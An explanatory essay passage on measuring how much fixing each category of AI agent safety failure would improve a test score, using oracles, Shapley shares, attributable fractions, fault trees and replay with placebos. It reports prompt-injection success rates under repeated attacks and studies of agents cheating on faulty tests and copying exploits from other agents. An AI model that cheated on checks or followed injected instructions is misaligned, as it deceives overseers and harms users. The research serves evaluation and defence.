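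Whenever the office agent is about to guess between two Johns, a person could choose the recipient instead, using only the address book and the user's replies. The run would then continue from that choice, so this method is similar to replaying failed runs.

More recent studies supply correct information instead of human labour. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of information that coding agents normally have to find for themselves, giving the agents one kind at a time. Without any of it, the agents fixed 23.2% of bugs.

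| Information supplied | Gain in bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Tests that existing features still work | 6.0 points |
| Where to edit the code | 13.9 points |
| Which functions to use | 14.5 points |
| The code that runs around the bug | 16.6 points |
| Tests that reproduce the bug | 44.1 points |

The gains add up to 95 points, although only 77 were missing, so the kinds of help partly substitute for one another. *TIDE*'s corrections, by contrast, reinforce one another.

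A test that reproduces the bug nearly gives away the answer, so the researchers replaced it with a plain description of the required behaviour, which reduced its contribution by only 4%. They also had a stronger model find the same information and pass it to a weaker one. Reproduction tests again helped most, but they added between 19 and 28 points, depending on the benchmark. The ranking of fixes seems to have changed less than the size of the gains when the help became more realistic.

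An oracle that replaces a component can introduce its own failures. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6-Astra planned a robot's actions, an oracle carried them out, and 77.8% of episodes succeeded. The oracle caused some of the failures. According to the instructions, the gripper would reopen after pressing a button, but it never did, so the model kept pressing. Attributing all of the missing 22 points to planning would therefore overestimate the gain from a better planner.

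Replacing every component with an ideal version at once is a useful check on the test itself. *PAIR* (2026), a study of household robots, combined ideal plans with ideal physical execution and completed all 40 test episodes. A lower result would have suggested that some tasks were impossible or that an ideal component was faulty. When *PAIR* tested the planner alone, the ideal executor either carried out wrong instructions literally or refused them. Correcting them would have hidden the planner's mistakes.

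### How the metric changes the answer

The gain from removing a category depends on the pass mark, even with the same runs and the same oracle. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, Bolya and colleagues found that perfect localisation would add 6.2 points to Mask R-CNN's score, and finding every missed object would add 7.0. At 0.9, where a box has to fit almost exactly, perfect localisation would add 55.1 points, and fixing any other type of error would add at most 5. A stricter safety judge could similarly change how the office agent's categories rank by gain.

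Security tests often fail a system if any of several attack attempts succeeds, since a real attacker can try again. Suppose a test has 10 attempts, and A and B independently make an attempt unsafe with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05. An attempt is safe with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and all ten are safe with probability 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%, so the failure rate is 79%. Without A it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, and without B it would be 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65%. Removing A gains 39 points and removing B gains 14. These add up to 53 points rather than 79 because in the other 26% of tests, A and B both occur among the ten attempts, so fixing only one would not prevent the failure.

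If *a* and *b* are the two probabilities and *k* is the number of attempts, the gain from removing A is

(1 − *b*)^*k* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*)

which is the chance that B never appears multiplied by the chance that A does. With one attempt, removing A gains 9.5 points and removing B gains 4.5, close to the full failure rate of 14.5%. With 100 attempts, removing A gains only 0.6 points and removing B almost nothing, because the other fault is nearly certain to appear. A developer who tried either fix alone would think it worthless, although the two together would take the failure rate from almost 100% to zero.

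Real attempts, like repeated runs of one task, are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% and 99% of the time. (Newer models do far better: The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5.)

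Recomputing the gain from the recorded attempts is therefore more reliable than using the formula. The evaluator marks as safe every attempt that failed only because of A, then checks whether each test still contains an unsafe attempt. This works only if testing continued after the first unsafe attempt, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether B would have appeared later. In the example above, counting every test that stopped on an A-only attempt as safe would give a gain of 52 points from removing A, instead of 39.

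As with the Claude 2 figures, the score depends on what is counted. Anthropic gave its own attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

Weighting failures by severity changes the order as well. Return to the simplified office agent, with one fault in each unsafe run, and suppose that breaking a constraint does five times as much harm as either of the other faults:

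| Category | Unsafe runs | Harm per run | Total harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 1 | 110 |
| B | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 150 |

C moves from last place to first, with 47% of the total harm. It overtakes A once its weight exceeds 110/30, or about 3.7. This threshold is worth reporting because people will disagree about the weights, which also depend on the application. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can adjust a slightly misplaced box around a tumour, but a robot may drop an object if the box is slightly off.

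Weights should apply to individual runs where possible, since one category can contain both trivial and grave failures. Suppose 27 of the C runs do 1 unit of harm each and the other 3 wipe a company's accounts, at 100 units each. Those three runs make up 60% of all the harm in the test. Another set of similar cases could easily have contained one such run or six, so the estimated gain from fixing C would be far less certain than you would expect from a count of 30.

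## When one failure has several causes

In the office agent's real table, 80 of the 200 unsafe runs have more than one of three faults: acting without necessary information (A), trusting a tool's output without checking it (B) and breaking a stated constraint (C). Marking every run with A as safe, as in the simplified example, assumes that fixing A would be enough to make them all safe. Runs that also have B or C might still be unsafe, depending on how the faults combined, which the labels don't record.

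### The least and the most a fix can gain

Suppose the agent emails a contract to the wrong John and, later in the same run, passes on a false sales figure without checking it. Either mistake alone makes the run unsafe, so fixing only one doesn't improve the score. In another run, the agent guesses which of two suppliers sent an invoice, then accepts the payment tool's "match found" without noticing that the match is for a different company. The payment goes wrong only because the agent both guessed and failed to check, so fixing either fault would make the run safe.

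Applying one pattern or the other to every run with several faults gives two extreme results for A:

| Categories present | Unsafe runs | Saved by fixing A, if any one fault is enough | Saved by fixing A, if all the faults were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A and B | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 110 |

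These totals give the range of 5 to 11 points already mentioned for an ideal fix for A, and no mixture of the two patterns can take the gain outside it. The same reasoning works for the other categories and for several fixes at once:

| Categories fixed | Gain if any one fault is enough | Gain if all the faults were needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 11 points |
| B | 4 points | 11 points |
| C | 3 points | 7 points |
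| A and B | 13 points | 17 points |
| A and C | 9 points | 16 points |
| B and C | 9 points | 15 points |
| A, B and C | 20 points | 20 points |

The bounds are valid only if the annotators labeled every cause of failure in each run. If they missed a B in 10 of the 50 A-only runs, fixing A might not make those runs pass, and the lower bound would fall to 4 points. If they missed an A in 10 of the B-only runs, the upper bound would rise to 12 points.

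The bounds also don't determine which category to fix first. In a run with A and B, only one of them may have caused the failure. Suppose C caused the failure in every run it shares with another fault, while either A or B alone would have caused the failure in the 40 runs that have just those two. Fixing C would then gain 7 points, A 5 and B 4, so C would be the best category to fix even though it has the smallest share. Replaying the mixed runs with one fault removed would show which fix gains the most.

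### Fixing categories in order

A team that plans to fix everything will want to know what each step adds. If any one fault is enough, fixing A, then B, then C saves 50, 80 and 70 runs. Fixing C, then B, then A saves 30, 60 and 110. A run becomes safe only when the last of its faults goes, so whichever category comes last collects all the runs it shares with the others. (*TIDE* found the same kind of order effect in object detection.)

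If every fault in a run was needed to make it fail, the credit goes to whichever category is fixed first, and fixing A, then B, then C saves 110, 60 and 30 runs. The score would go from 80% to 91%, 97% and 100% over three releases, instead of 85%, 93% and 100%. These are the right figures for a team with a settled plan. They match the primary-label counts from the section on labelling, because choosing A over B over C for every run has the same effect as assuming that A is fixed first and that fixing it rescues every run with an A fault.

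A team without a settled plan has no reason to prefer one order. The usual answer comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to average over all of them. A category's Shapley share is

φ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with the category added) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of categories, *S* is the set already fixed when the category's turn comes, *v* is the number of runs saved by fixing a set, and the sum covers all *n*! orders. With three categories there are six orders. If any one fault is enough, they give:

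| Order of fixing | Runs credited to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 110 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| B, C, A | 110 | 40 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 110 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 110 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 78.3 | 73.3 | 48.3 |

The averages add up to 200, with no run counted twice. But they would be the same if each failure had required all of the run's faults. Fixing any one fault would then prevent the failure, so the credit for the run would go to the first fault fixed instead of the last. Across all possible orders, each fault comes first as often as it comes last, so a run with *k* labels still gives 1/*k* to each. For A, that makes 50 + 40/2 + 10/2 + 10/3 = 78.3.

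So A's share could be 78 runs for each of two agents, even though fixing A would gain 5 points for one and 11 for the other. That share is equivalent to 7.8 points, which is near the middle of the range only because the credit is split equally, so it is not evidence that the true gain is near the middle.

A component's share of a score can be far from the effect of removing it. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what language models lose by working in pairs, gives an example. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.932 without the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano and 0.756 with it. The weaker model's Shapley share of the joint score was still positive, at 0.088. Anyone who took this as its contribution would keep the weaker model, although removing it would raise the score by 0.176.

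Shapley shares divide a total fairly. They add up to the total, categories with interchangeable effects get equal shares, and a category that never makes a difference gets nothing. No other rule meets these three conditions and also gives shares that add up when two sets of runs are pooled. If three teams own the three faults and have to split the cost of 200 incidents, Shapley shares are a reasonable way to do it. Even then, splitting each run equally is fair only if the faults contributed equally. If A did all the harm in a run and B was incidental, A should be assigned the whole run, so the teams need to know something about causes before they can divide the cost.

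### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists have debated the same problem with diseases for decades. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would disappear if a risk factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. For the office agent's category A, it is 25% of unsafe runs if any one of a run's faults is enough to make it unsafe, and 55% if all of them are needed.

Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, because removing either of two risk factors may prevent the same case of disease. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) uses a hypothetical example of five people who died after exposure to various risks. Removing hepatitis C alone would have saved 60% of them, as would removing smoking alone, and removing both would have saved 80%. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of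 effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) cites a real study of a childhood brain tumour that attributed 55.8% of cases to birthweight, 52.1% to the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat, and 79.1% to the two together. The researchers had already adjusted each factor's figure for the other factor, which many people would expect to remove the double counting.

Attributable fractions can also mislead when they add up to less than 100%. If any one fault is enough to cause a failure, fixing both A and B would save 130 of the 200 runs, or 65%, even though their attributable fractions are 25% and 20%. Adding those fractions would wrongly suggest that 55% of failures are due to other causes.

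One remedy is the sequential attributable fraction, which credits each factor only with what it adds to those already removed. In a Norwegian study of chronic cough that Mason and Tu describe, smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust is credited with the additional 10.0%. The average attributable fraction is the mean of these fractions over all orders of removal, which is the same as the Shapley share. For the office agent, it is 39% for A, 37% for B and 24% for C.

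Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, show how to keep the calculation manageable. The 14 failure modes of MAST, the list for multi-agent systems, can be removed in 87 billion different orders. But the effect of removing a factor depends only on which others have already been removed, so a program needs to evaluate only 16,384 combinations. For ten or more factors, they suggest sampling orders at random.

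Mason and Tu object to averaging because it rests on imaginary scenarios in which one factor vanishes while the others stay as common. Estimates that assume an ideal fix have the same weakness. Epidemiologists also disagree about whether sums above 100% need a remedy, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. I don't think such sums need one when the goal is to choose what to fix first, because a developer needs to know what each fix would gain, and those gains don't need to add up to 100%.

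### Using the safe runs to narrow the range

Epidemiologists seldom see how a particular patient's disease developed, so they compare people who have a risk factor with people who don't. A developer could do the same with evaluation runs if someone labelled the safe runs as well.

Suppose A also occurs in 90 of the 800 safe runs, where the agent guessed right. That makes 200 runs with A, of which 110 (55%) are unsafe, and 800 without A, of which 90 (11.25%) are unsafe. If fixing A lowered the unsafe rate in those 200 runs to 11.25%, only 22.5 of them would be unsafe. The fix would then prevent 87.5 unsafe runs and gain 8.75 points, which is a single estimate instead of a range from 5 to 11.

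That assumption may not hold, because the agent may guess mostly in long, confusing tasks that tend to go wrong anyway. If those tasks would have failed 25% of the time without A, fixing A would save only 60 runs, a gain of 6 points. Comparing runs of the same task with and without A would remove much of this problem.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's probability of necessity applies the same idea to a single failure. Given that A was present and the run was unsafe, how likely is it that the run would have been safe without A? In symbols,

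PN = P(safe without A | A present and run unsafe)

This probability converts a category's share into its gain:

gain = unsafe rate × share × PN = 20 points × 0.55 × PN = 11 points × PN

Based on the labels, PN for A is between 50/110 (45%) and 100%, which gives the same 5 and 11 as before. Comparing the failure rates gives a PN of (0.55 − 0.1125)/0.55, or about 80%, which matches the earlier figure of 8.75.

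Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out when data like these give an exact answer and when they give only bounds. The answer is exact if runs with and without A are comparable in every other respect and A never makes a run safer. If only the first condition holds, the 80% becomes a minimum. Removing A might then make more than 87.5 of the unsafe runs safe, but it would also make some safe runs unsafe, and the net gain would still be 8.75 points. When part of the causal structure is known, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by excluding possibilities that contradict it.

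A companion measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that adding A to a safe run without it would have made that run unsafe. With the figures above, it would be about 49%. *TopoBench* measured something close to this by planting errors in correct puzzle solutions.

### The cause of a failure and the gain from removing it

Suppose the agent emails the wrong John at step 4 and passes on a false figure at step 9. Without the first error, the run would still have become unsafe at step 9, though most people reading the record would call that error the cause because it did the first harm.

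*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes etiologic cases from excess cases, partly because a court hearing a lawsuit may want to know how likely it is that a particular chemical caused a particular person's illness. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped to cause the disease when it occurred. An excess case would not have occurred at all during the study without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases would have happened anyway, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calls these redundant.

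If any one fault is enough to make a run fail, fault A accounts for 50 excess cases in the office agent. Suppose that A also caused the first harm in 45 of the 60 runs it shares with other faults. A then has 95 etiologic cases, or 47.5% of all failures, but fixing it still gains only 5 points, because the other faults would still make the shared runs fail. Methods that look for the earliest unsafe step, as *ForesightSafety-SAGE* does, are closer to counting etiologic cases, and a developer who treats those counts as gains will overestimate what a fix would achieve.

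*Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the field's usual formulas estimate excess cases, meaning those that would not have occurred without the exposure. The formulas generally understate the number of etiologic cases, meaning those the exposure helped cause, by an unknown amount. Evaluators of AI agents have the opposite difficulty. They can often see directly from an agent's record which fault did the harm, but not how the run would have gone without that fault.

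Redundant cases may still be worth fixing. An agent that leaks a contract and reports a false figure does more damage than one that only reports the false figure. A pass/fail score counts each run as one failure, so fixing A in those 45 runs would prevent harm without changing the score.

### Importance measures from engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft draw fault trees, which show how component failures combine into an accident. An OR gate means any one failure is enough, and an AND gate means all of them are needed. Because the tree records which gate applies, engineers can calculate what can't be determined from the office agent's labels.

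They then rank components with several measures, which correspond closely to quantities introduced earlier. The values below are for category A and assume, as before, that A also appears in 90 safe runs and that runs with and without A are otherwise comparable.

| Measure | What it measures | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Share of failures in which A played a part | up to 55% |
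| Birnbaum importance | Difference in failure rate between runs with and without A | 43.75 points |
| Risk reduction | Fall in the failure rate if A never happened | 8.75 points |
| Risk achievement worth | Factor by which the failure rate would rise if A always happened | 2.75 |

Risk reduction is the category gain, and it equals the Birnbaum importance multiplied by how often the fault occurs. Fault A occurs in 20% of runs. The two factors have different remedies. A developer can make the agent guess less often, or make a wrong guess less harmful, for example by holding every email for a minute so that the user can cancel it.

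Fussell–Vesely importance is 55% if A contributed to every failure it appears in, and lower if it was sometimes incidental. Engineers often use it interchangeably with the proportional risk reduction. This causes little error in a well-built plant, because failures are so rare that two separate causes of an accident seldom occur together. With 80 mixed runs out of 200, the two measures can differ by a factor of two. If any one fault is enough to cause a failure, A has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 55% and a proportional risk reduction of 25%.

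Most safety breakdowns have no equivalent of risk achievement worth, which measures how much the failure rate would rise if a fault always occurred. It would help in deciding what to protect. For example, if a cheaper model guessed every time, the failure rate could rise from 20% to 55%. A fault that almost never happens now can still have a high value, which is a reason to keep the check that prevents it.

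### How much faults overlap in practice

The width of the range of possible gains depends on how many failed runs have more than one fault. There are few published figures on this, and some that look relevant are not.

Cemri and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three broad groups of failures, which they take as evidence that the groups capture different things. Correlations between individual failure modes reached 0.63. The researchers warn that an automated judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms, so some of that overlap could come from the judge rather than the agents.

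Two faults with a low correlation can still occur together often, however. Among the office agent's 200 unsafe runs, 50 contain both A and B, even though the correlation between them is −0.21. The correlation is negative because every unsafe run must have some fault, so a run without A is more likely to have B. Adding the 800 safe runs, and assuming they contain no faults, changes the correlation to +0.39 but doesn't change the number of runs with both faults, and estimates of gains depend only on the counts.

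*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for running different agent benchmarks under the same conditions, lets a language model assign several failure categories to one run. Its published percentages are shares of labels, as MAST's appear to be, so they add up to 100% and don't show how often categories overlap. For Gemini 3 Flash, faulty reasoning accounts for 52.1% of labels. That would be 52.1% of failed runs if each had one label, but about 76% if they averaged 1.45 labels, as the office agent's did. Publishing the average number of labels per run would let readers convert one figure into the other, but they would still need the table of combinations to calculate a lower bound.

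Label shares are also easy to mistake for Shapley shares, but a run with three faults counts three times in the label shares and only once in the Shapley shares. The office agent's label shares of 38%, 38% and 24% are close to its Shapley shares of 39%, 37% and 24%, but the difference can be much larger when faults overlap more.

Sun and colleagues give the most useful figures. In their experiments, two copies of a model each see half of a puzzle, such as part of a maze, and have to solve it by exchanging messages. A judge checks each conversation for four faults: making a claim that neither half supports, never asking the partner for a specific fact, never writing out the combined picture, and accepting an answer without working through it again. The failed conversations divide like this:

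| Number of faults | Share of failed conversations |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 12.8% |
| One | 20.2% |
| Two | 22.5% |
| Three | 22.7% |
| Four | 21.8% |

Two thirds of the failures have at least two faults, compared with 40% for the office agent. If any one fault is enough to cause a failure, the four fixes, each applied separately, would prevent only the failures with a single fault, which are 20.2% of all failures. Failing to write out the combined picture was never the only fault, so the lower bound on the gain from fixing it is zero.

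The researchers also tackled the faults together by adding four instructions to the prompt, one to address each fault. This raised the average score by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then left out one instruction at a time.

| Instruction left out | Remaining gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Make only supported claims | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| Ask the partner for facts | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Write out the combined picture | 0.075 | 0.004 |
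| Work through the answer again | 0.027 | 0.052 |

The losses add up to 0.123, which is more than the whole gain, as one would expect if any one fault is enough to cause a failure. For the office agent, leaving A out of a complete set of fixes would bring back all 110 failed runs in that category. Doing the same for each category in turn would bring back 290 in total, although only 200 runs failed. If a failure required all of its faults, the losses would add up to just 120. Sun and colleagues' result is weak evidence, since each gain is uncertain by 0.02 to 0.035 either way and an instruction is far from an ideal fix. But any developer with several fixes ready could run the test with little extra work.

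The experiment also shows that overlapping labels can badly mislead a statistical analysis. Failing to combine the two views was the best single predictor of a poor result, and adding failure to rework the answer to the model barely improved the prediction. Going by the instructions, failure to rework the answer should matter more. The two faults usually occur together, so the data contain few conversations that could be used to separate their effects.

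### When one fault causes or hides another

An ideal fix for A leaves B unchanged, which makes no sense if A led to B. Suppose that in all 40 runs with just A and B, the agent guessed the wrong customer, opened that customer's file, and trusted a bad figure in it. Without the guess, it would never have opened the file. Fixing A would then save 90 runs even if any one fault is enough to fail a run, so its lower bound would be 9 points instead of 5.

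Mason and Tu propose crediting causes in causal order in such cases. In their example, smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight raises the risk of intellectual disability. They credit smoking first, including any harm it does through birthweight, and credit birthweight only with what is left. For the office agent, that would mean crediting A with the errors it leads to and B with those that arise independently. The annotators would have to record which errors are which, and should do so while reading the runs, because nobody can recover this from the counts.

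Sometimes the faults can't be separated. In one of Sun and colleagues' mazes, an agent proposed a single move and its partner ended the conversation three messages later. Neither had written out the combined map, so they had nothing to recheck the route against. A developer could merge the two categories, but the results with the four instructions are a reason to keep them separate, because once a prompt makes the agents write out the map, whether anyone checks the route can be assessed separately.

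One fault can also hide another. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes a definition of antagonism in which one factor blocks the effect that another would have had alone. Badly formatted tool calls can block unsafe actions in this way. When Zhu and colleagues ran AGENT-SAFETYBENCH through *UniACE*, which has a more forgiving way of calling tools, the safety score of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 31.2% to 21.0% and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 37.3% to 22.9%. After reading the records, they suggest that more actions went through, including unsafe ones that formatting errors had previously stopped.

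The same can happen between two safety faults. In the office agent's 50 A-only runs, 20 may have ended as soon as the agent sent the email to the wrong person, before it could commit B. If the agent would have committed B in a quarter of those 20 runs had they continued, fixing A would save 45 runs instead of 50. The lower bound of 5 points therefore holds only for an ideal fix, which by definition removes A without a new fault replacing it.

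### When one run affects another

All these calculations treat each run as independent. That is reasonable when an agent works alone and starts afresh each time, but many agents now share files, messages and records of earlier work, so a fault in one run can cause the same fault in the next.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid also planted honest agents, and where these stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated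 rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

The gap between 44% and 2% may exaggerate the neighbours' influence, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others and agents could only copy neighbours working on the same problem. Vaid's smaller experiments are more convincing because they control what each agent sees. When a record of six teammates' work included one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With a warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. In a separate experiment with teams of seven and an empty record, none of the 155 agents cheated.

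In a 2026 case, OpenAI agents picked up exploits from a message board that other agents were using. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore be agents already inclined to cheat finding the same board, and removing it would prevent less cheating than the spread suggests.

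A category's estimated gain depends on whether the agents were tested together. Suppose that 15 of the office agent's 30 C-only runs broke a constraint unprompted, and that each breach led to an average of 0.5 more through copying, for a total of 15/(1 − 0.5) = 30. Testing every agent alone would reveal only the first 15, so an ideal fix for C would seem to gain 1.5 points from those runs instead of 3. Halving the copying would reduce the total to 15/(1 − 0.25) = 20, but testing every agent alone would show no improvement.

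Catching a fault doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. A scoring rule that counts a blocked action as safe would leave out that action's effect on later runs.

How much this matters depends on the model and the task. Most of Vaid's experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

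Linked runs also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the correlation between agents in the same network were only 0.05, the adjustment used earlier for repeated tasks would divide the number of runs by 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so 3,072 agents in 12 networks would provide about as much information as 223 independent runs. An evaluator who bootstraps such data should resample whole networks, not single agents.

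## Testing a fix by replaying failed runs

The labels on the office agent's runs can't settle whether fixing one fault would make a run safe when a second fault is also present. Replaying the run often can. Replay means restoring a recorded run to an earlier step, changing something, and letting it continue. For a run in which the agent guessed which John to email, the procedure is:

1. Restore everything to the moment before the email: the conversation so far, the mailbox, the address book and the customer records.
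2. Change one thing. Here, replace the email with a question asking the user which John they mean.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, with the same model, instructions and tools.
4. Judge the result by the same rule as the original run.
5. Repeat the first four steps several times, because the agent may act differently each time.

A language model usually plays the user and answers the agent's question. It should have only the information the original user had. Otherwise, some replayed runs may succeed that would have failed with a real user.

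If most of the continuations are safe, the guess was probably necessary for the failure. If the agent asks about John but still passes on a false sales figure, that second fault was enough to make the run unsafe.

### Editing a failed run

DoVer, which Ma and colleagues released in December 2025, tests explanations of failure in this way. They applied it mainly to Magentic-One, a multi-agent system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. When a plan fails, the orchestrator makes a new one, so a run may contain several attempts, called trials. A language model reads each trial, suggests what went wrong, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions. DoVer then runs the system three times from each edited message.

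| Tasks | Edited trials | Continuations that succeeded | Explanation confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general research), all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

An explanation counts as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two of them but made little or no progress. Together, these outcomes cover about 30% to 60% of explanations, depending on the tasks. On maths problems, with a different multi-agent system, 49% of continuations succeeded.

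One refuted hypothesis from the language model was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again.

Many inconclusive results came from agents that did not or could not follow the edit. One of DoVer's edits required an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive. A developer who counts inconclusive replays as evidence against a fix might therefore reject one that would work if the agent had the right tools.

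Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run. This makes sense for research tasks, because only one trial has to find the answer, so repairing any of them is enough. In safety tests, however, one harmful action usually makes the whole run unsafe, however well the system behaves at other steps. The exceptions are failures that needed two faults together, like the supplier payment described earlier.

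### Why a replay needs a placebo

DoVer's success rates include continuations that might have succeeded without any edit, because an agent that failed once may do better the next time by chance.

Suppose every one of the office agent's 1,000 test cases had the same 20% chance of an unsafe run. Restarting the 200 unsafe runs with a useless fix would make about 160 of them safe, and the developer might conclude that the fix prevents 80% of failures. But restarting the 800 safe runs would make about 160 of those unsafe, so the overall score would stay about the same. This is regression to the mean. The effect is smaller in real test cases because they differ in difficulty, but measuring it requires a comparison with the placebo, a replay from the same step with the original action unchanged.

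Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around the placebo. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the complete record of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must choose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues from the replacement five times. It also continues five times after repeating its own original action at that step. The score is the difference:

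causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

The diagnoser can't slip the agent any advice, because the software deletes explanatory text from the replacement action and shortens the remaining text.

When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, beat its placebo by 51.3 points (95% interval: 40 to 63).

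Subtracting the 27.7% random-step figure from every model's success rate would be a mistake. It would have cut Grok's estimated effect nearly in half. Grok's replacements succeeded 55.8% of the time, so the placebo at the steps it chose must have succeeded only about 4.5% of the time. This is probably because Grok tended to choose the step where the agent made its mistake. A placebo there repeats the mistake, while a placebo from an earlier step gives the agent a new chance to avoid it.

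One of their examples makes this clearer. A customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent issued the refunds but sent an incomplete email at step 43. The 13 diagnosers proposed these changes:

| Change | Diagnosers | Successes after the change | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a better email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5, depending on the order | 0 of 5 |
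| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The placebo at step 42 repeated a correct refund and let the agent write the email again. The agent wrote it properly three times out of five, so changing the refund spoiled a run that had a good chance of recovering. Without the placebo, the change would have looked harmless but unhelpful.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a diagnoser that agrees with others about the decisive step is better at repairing the run. Their label for each run was the step that the other models chose most often. Across the 13 models, agreement with this label had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with causal repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the label most often (on 87% of the runs) but ranked eighth at repair. The true correlation may be stronger, because the repair ranking is uncertain. None of the 78 differences in repair between pairs of models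 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A developer can trust the average for a category more than the result for any one run, because averages over many runs were more stable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, the average effect of its repairs was 33.5 points instead of 37.1. But it chose a different step in 26% of the runs, and the effect on a single run changed by 21 points on average.

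These scores apply only to persistent failures. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three attempts and recovered in at most one of five replays started from its first irreversible action. That left 62 of 124 failures. This selection makes a good test of diagnosers, but an evaluator estimating the gain from fixing a category has to include the less persistent failures too, because they also lower the score.

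### Repairs and lucky reruns

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of repair methods' success is due to luck. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures in a data set called SymFail. Three annotators independently chose a primary category for each failure and the earliest step where someone could have intervened. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. Their agreement on the primary category had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and decided the final labels.

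The researchers then tried six ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Tries allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from scratch | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with a critic's comments | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

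The last method uses rules and a judge to look for four symptoms: breaking a constraint, repeating work without progress, carrying on despite an unresolved problem, and acting against one's own plan. The replay system, SymTrace, restores the run to the point where a symptom appeared and adds an instruction aimed at that symptom. One such intervention repaired nearly three times as many failures as restarting from scratch three times. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much from giving the right instruction, because the random-step method did neither.

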